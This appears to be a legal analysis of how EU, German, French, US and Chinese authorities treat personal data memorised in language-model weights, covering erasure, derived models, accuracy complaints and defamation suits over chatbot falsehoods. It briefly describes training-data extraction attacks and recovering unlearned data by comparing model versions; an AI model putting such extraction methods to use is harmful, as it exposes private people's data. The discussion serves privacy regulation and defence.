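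The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view five months later. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the authorities say that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though the parameters look nothing like the original text. They consider a model anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if both of these are very unlikely for every person whose data went into its training:

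- Somebody extracts the person's data directly from the model, including by using its probabilities.
- A user obtains the data by sending the model prompts, intentionally or not.

The assessment must cover every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB tells authorities to consider the training data, the context of the release, the money and time an attacker would need, and the available technology, but it sets no numerical threshold. Authorities may reach different conclusions about a model that only employees can use and a public model that an unknown number of people can attack.

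Suppose a model outputs Ilse's telephone number once in 2,500 attempts. Someone using a hosted service that allows only 20 attempts has less than a 1% chance of generating it, while someone who downloads the weights and makes 10,000 attempts has a 98% chance. The same weights might therefore pass the test when they are kept inside a company and fail it when they are on a public download site.

The test is also strict because it protects each person separately. A model with a low average rate of memorisation still fails if it readily outputs one journalist's number. Some models fail because they are designed to output personal data, such as one fine-tuned to answer questions about particular people with details from its training data.

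| Question | EDPB | Hamburg authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the weights contain personal data? | Sometimes, so authorities must assess each model | No |
| Can Ilse ask for erasure from the weights? | Yes, if the model is not anonymous and the GDPR's conditions for erasure apply | No, only from inputs and outputs |
| Does the GDPR cover answers about her? | Yes | Yes |
| Can unlawful training affect a later deployer? | Yes, if personal data remain in the model | No |

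Germany's federal data protection commissioner takes a position closer to the EDPB's, saying that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025). The EDPB's opinion guides national authorities, but a court could still disagree with it. The Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the question when the Hamburg authority wrote its paper.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

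In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to reduce companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed on a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, press release). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for example) and simplify the rules for AI training. Keeping the definition matters because a narrower one might have excluded some models' weights.

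EU member states have adopted a position on changing the GDPR for talks with the European Parliament. The current GDPR continues to apply unless the two sides agree on a new text and adopt it. The privacy campaign group noyb claims in *AI* (2026) that the change has massive loopholes for AI, but wrongly says that member states "passed" it.

### What developers, deployers and makers of derived models must do

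A developer that trains on personal data needs a legal basis. Many rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to have a lawful and specific purpose, to be unable to achieve it in a less intrusive way, and to balance it against the interests of the people in the data. The EDPB lists safeguards that can help with the last condition, including leaving out websites that object to scraping, replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, and letting people report that a model has memorised their data.

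A developer that claims its model is anonymous must be able to show this, for example with records of how it filtered the training text and tested the model against attacks. If training broke the law, an authority can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the data set. If deleting only part is impossible, the authority may order the developer to delete the whole data set or even the model, if that is proportionate. For an open-weight model, such an order would remove the developer's copy and its download page, but not other people's copies.

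A deployer must be able to justify its own use of a model that still contains personal data. The EDPB expects a deployer to check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. A hospital that uses a model for decisions about patients should check more thoroughly than a shop that uses one to describe shoes. But most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training text, so the deployer may be able to do little more than read a general summary of it and search for past rulings.

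The EDPB also gives weight to filters that a deployer cannot circumvent. Downloadable models usually have none, which makes the deployer's position harder to justify. Even under the Hamburg authority's view, an organisation that runs a model locally must be able to answer people's requests about the model's inputs and outputs, and should add its own filters against data extraction. But the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so it may not cover a hobbyist who asks a model on their laptop about a neighbour and tells nobody else.

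France's data protection authority, CNIL, assigns responsibility partly by where an answer came from. According to its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), when a system produces personal data by statistical inference from details in the prompt, the user is responsible for that data, not the system's provider. This exception does not apply if the output comes from the model's "memory".

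CNIL's distinction is hard to apply because telling a memorised email address from a guessed one requires a test with matched controls, which Ilse probably cannot run herself.

People who fine-tune a model and publish the result have their own legal duties. The Hamburg authority says that anyone who fine-tunes on personal data needs a legal basis and must respect people's rights, and it recommends using synthetic data where possible. If the original weights also contain personal data, the maker of the derived model may be a controller for those data too. The EDPB leaves these roles to be decided case by case. A clinic that publishes a model fine-tuned on its patients' notes could be responsible both for the notes and for an address that the original developer left in the weights.

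### Why erasure is hard after release

If Ilse asks a developer to erase her data, the developer must first find it. CNIL accepts that developers usually cannot identify which weights encode a particular person. It recommends that the developer ask her for details that might help, such as the relevant username or page, and then run a prepared set of prompts to see what the model outputs about her. If the developer finds nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, it should tell her so.

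The GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Models in the dark* that this could become a loophole, because a developer could refuse requests by arguing that it cannot find anyone in its model's weights. They add that searching the training text cannot show whether the weights contain a person's data, since a model memorises only some of that text.

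When a developer does find Ilse's data, the most reliable remedy is to delete it from the training text and train the model again. CNIL says developers should consider retraining whenever it is not disproportionate, which depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and what harm a leak would do. A developer can combine several requests in one round of retraining. The developer normally has one month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous.

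Those deadlines are short compared with most release schedules. If a developer publishes new weights every six months, as the makers of Apertus plan to do, and requests arrive evenly through the year, about half of the people making them will wait more than three months for a corrected model.

Legal opinion is divided on how much the cost of retraining should matter. Graßhoff and colleagues cite Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that people can demand full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. But they also quote a 2026 version of CNIL's guidance, under which a controller may in principle reject a request if retraining would be very expensive. Unlearning costs less, but its effects on open weights may not last.

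A corrected model then has to reach everyone who uses the old one. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish these situations:

| How people use the model | What the controller must do after an erasure |
| --- | --- |
| Through a hosted service only | Update its own copy |
| As a copy given to known recipients | Tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| As a public download | Take reasonable steps to inform other controllers, considering technology and cost |

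CNIL suggests a contract that requires known recipients to use only a regularly updated version of the model. That works poorly for a public download, because the developer does not know who has the model. Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everybody, and cite Meta's count of more than a billion Llama downloads. They suggest that published models could include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does, but users could decline the updates.

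The duty to inform others after publishing data covers erasure but not correction. So if an open-weight model names the wrong employer for someone, that person may do better to ask for the false claim to be erased than to ask for it to be corrected.

A new release can make the problem worse. Graßhoff and colleagues cite attacks that recover the removed data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. A hosted service can withdraw the old model, which makes the comparison harder. With open weights, both versions may stay available, and someone could compare them to work out which personal details the developer wanted to remove.

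### Tracing and testing related models

Even if one developer corrects a model, other people may have published variants of it. Graßhoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark" because the person whose data they contain usually doesn't know they exist. CNIL has built a tool called Genmod to show how the models are connected.

CNIL first released Genmod in November 2025. Berkouk and Charles (2025) explain the risk with an example in *Open source AI project*, the original description of Genmod. Someone trains a model on a data set that contains personal data, a second person builds a new model from it, and a third builds another from that. Each later model is likely to contain the same data. That may overstate the risk after extensive further training, since the Hubble experiment found that models gradually lose text that training no longer repeats.

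Users can enter a model's name in Genmod to see which models it came from and which models people have made from it. The August 2026 version, described in CNIL's *AI* (2026), added an English interface and can rebuild its database every week. A search through all generations takes about twenty seconds and lists the most downloaded models first. If Ilse knows that one model outputs her telephone number, she can use Genmod to find others that may do the same.

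Genmod does not test those models, remove data from them or contact their makers. It relies on public listings on Hugging Face, so it cannot show private copies on company servers or variants published only elsewhere. It also lists models rather than the products that use them, so Ilse would not learn which letting agency or employer runs one.

The lists can also be too long to check. Gemma has more than 100,000 variants, and if each took five minutes to download and test, a single computer would need almost a year to get through them. An investigator would have to start with the most popular variants, which is one reason the order of the results is useful.

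CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announces a separate project, also called PANAME, to build a software library for testing whether models leak personal data. CNIL is working on it with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government technology centre PEReN and the research project IPoP. Many such tests already exist, but researchers wrote them for experiments, with no common standard, and a small company may not know which to choose. The partners planned to work for 18 months from June 2025 and to publish some or all of the library as open source.

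Genmod and PANAME would work well together, because Genmod can find related models and PANAME could test them. A clean result from PANAME would still depend on which attacks it includes, and newer attacks may succeed years after an authority has relied on that result.

### Correcting false statements

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. According to CNIL, personal data can include completely false outputs about an identifiable person, such as an invented conviction.

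In March 2025, noyb relied on the accuracy rule in a complaint about OpenAI to Norway's data protection authority. A Norwegian man had received ChatGPT output that falsely described him as convicted of a serious crime and included true details about his home town and children. Noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes does not make false personal data lawful. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

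By then ChatGPT could search the web, and it no longer repeated the story. Noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. But as with Gemma's story about the senator, there may be no stored claim to delete. The developer could still train the model to decline such questions or to stop making that claim.

The Norwegian complaint concerns a hosted service, whose provider can add a search tool or block a name. If a company runs an open-weight model that generates the same story for customers, that company is the obvious first target for an accuracy complaint. The Hamburg authority would not extend the complaint to the model itself, since it thinks the accuracy rule does not apply there. Under the EDPB's approach, the man might also have a claim against the developer, but he would first have to address whether the weights contain personal data about him.

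### Starbuck v. Google

In the United States, people who object to false statements by chatbots have mainly sued for defamation. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025, and a US senator raised his case in her complaint about Gemma. Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026.

The case concerns 22 sets of statements between 14 August and 17 October 2025, most of which accused Starbuck of crimes or sexual misconduct. Starbuck's *Complaint* attributes many of the August statements to Gemma. It calls Gemma a tool that Google hosts and powers with Gemini, although Gemma is a separate family of open-weight models. Adams repeats the description of Gemma as a chatbot and calls all the products together "Google AI". The ruling does not discuss open weights, so it does not settle who would be liable if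 somebody else had run a downloaded copy.

At this early stage, Adams had to accept Starbuck's factual claims and ask only whether he could possibly win. Google made three arguments for dismissal:

| Google's argument | Why Adams rejected it for now |
| --- | --- |
| Starbuck did not show that other people received the statements | He described two people who had asked him about such claims, and alleged that Google's AI had given false statements to 2,843,917 users |
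| He did not show "actual malice" | His lawyers had written to Google twice before the first of the 22 statements |
| He did not show damage under Tennessee law | He described emotional distress, which can be enough |

Actual malice means that the people responsible for a statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck must eventually prove this with clear and convincing evidence, because both sides treat him as a public figure. Adams had not seen the two letters and did not know which false claims they mentioned. She accepted that the letters might have reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who might then have done nothing.

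The figure of 2,843,917 users came from Google's AI, as did an alleged admission that Google had deliberately built in a bias against people like Starbuck. Adams thought the AI might be able to track its users and examine its own design. The AI's answers are very weak evidence, because a model can invent facts about itself just as it can invent a person's birthday. Adams did not find that either claim was true, and said that Starbuck may have difficulty proving who received the statements.

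Adams also postponed deciding how Google's warnings about inaccurate answers affect the claim. Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim in May 2025. That court had evidence of which warnings OpenAI had shown and how the reader understood the answer, but Adams had no evidence of what Google's users saw. Google had also accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so she did not decide that question either.

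Google has also argued that Starbuck misused developer tools to make the models hallucinate. The ruling does not address this as a separate defence, though Adams declined to assume that manipulative prompts had produced the alleged admission of bias. Google said something similar about AI Studio when it withdrew Gemma from the site. The argument could help Google show that few people saw the statements and that those who did had reason to distrust them. It would be less helpful to a company that put Gemma into a public app.

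The letters to Google would also have a different effect if the case concerned downloaded copies. Adams's reasoning about malice depends partly on the possibility that Google could have corrected its products but chose not to. With downloaded copies, Google could at most stop offering the same weights or publish a corrected version, and the ruling does not decide whether it would have to do either.

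Claims Journal reports that Starbuck earlier brought a similar case over a Meta chatbot but dropped it. That case also ended without a decision on who is responsible when an open-weight model makes a false statement.

### Rulings in China and Germany

Courts elsewhere have considered false AI statements under different rules. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a user's claim over wrong information a chatbot had given about a university. The chatbot had promised to pay compensation if it was wrong. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise for its provider, and that the provider was liable only if it was at fault. It found that the provider had taken reasonable care, including by warning users about errors.

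A German court was stricter with xAI. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against the company, treating a false statement by its chatbot Grok as xAI's own. Grok had posted on X that the campaign group Campact received public money.

The outcomes differ partly because the Chinese user sought money for an error in an answer to his own question, while Campact sought an injunction to stop xAI from spreading a false claim about it. German law allows such an injunction without proof of fault. Someone like Ilse is in Campact's position, since she has not used the chatbot or agreed to any warning.

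Both rulings concern hosted services only. Each provider ran the model and delivered the answer itself, so neither court had to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in a case against OpenAI that its models had memorised song lyrics, and that the lyrics in the weights were copies under copyright law. OpenAI offered those models as a hosted service, but the court's reasoning about weights could also apply to downloadable models. It conflicts with the Hamburg data protection authority's view that models store only abstract patterns. However, the ruling concerns whether weights reproduce a work under copyright law, so it does not settle whether they contain information about a person under the GDPR.

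### Should the law apply only when a model discloses something?

The International Center for Law and Economics, a US research organisation, argues that the law should regulate disclosures rather than weights. Its brief, *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), says that memorisation of personal data is "atypical" and happens mainly with text that appears many times. One study it cites confirmed 604 pieces of memorised text in more than 600,000 outputs from GPT-2, or about 0.1%. In a later study of several open models, between 0.03% and 1.4% of outputs contained recoverable training text.

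Stout adds that US federal privacy laws mostly apply to particular organisations and uses. The law on health records, for example, covers hospitals and insurers but does not make a general AI developer responsible for health information in its training text. The law on consumer reports may apply when a company uses a model to decide who gets credit, a job or a flat. On this view, the letting agency whose model invented a debt for Ilse could face a claim, but the model's weights would not themselves be unlawful.

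Stout also warns against treating a hallucination as proof of a leak. If the law did so, developers might restrict useful models because of statements that came from no stored record. His objection to careless use of evidence is sound, and it fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that many correct email addresses were probably guesses. But it doesn't justify leaving people without a remedy for false statements, which Stout accepts may raise separate questions of accuracy or defamation.

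The low rates are less reassuring than they look. The researchers in the GPT-2 study checked only 1,800 selected outputs by hand, so 0.1% is a minimum for the full set. Stout also describes telephone numbers as highly predictable text, although their digits usually follow no pattern.

Under data protection law, the EDPB's test requires a very low likelihood for each person, so an average across all outputs is of little use in assessing the case of someone like Rob Price. The GDPR covers storage as well as disclosure, so Ilse does not have to wait until a stranger has her address. European law still leaves room for Stout's concern about cost, because authorities must choose proportionate measures.

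Since January 2025, California's privacy statute has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This goes further than Stout suggests when he says that the state's privacy law does not expressly treat weights as personal information.

Stout's proposal also works better for hosted models than for open ones. He counts output filters among the safeguards that make leaks rare, but a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them. A rule that applies only to disclosure would let Ilse act against a company whose chatbot gives out her number. It would do little about someone who extracts the number at home and never tells her, unless the law counted publishing the weights as disclosure.
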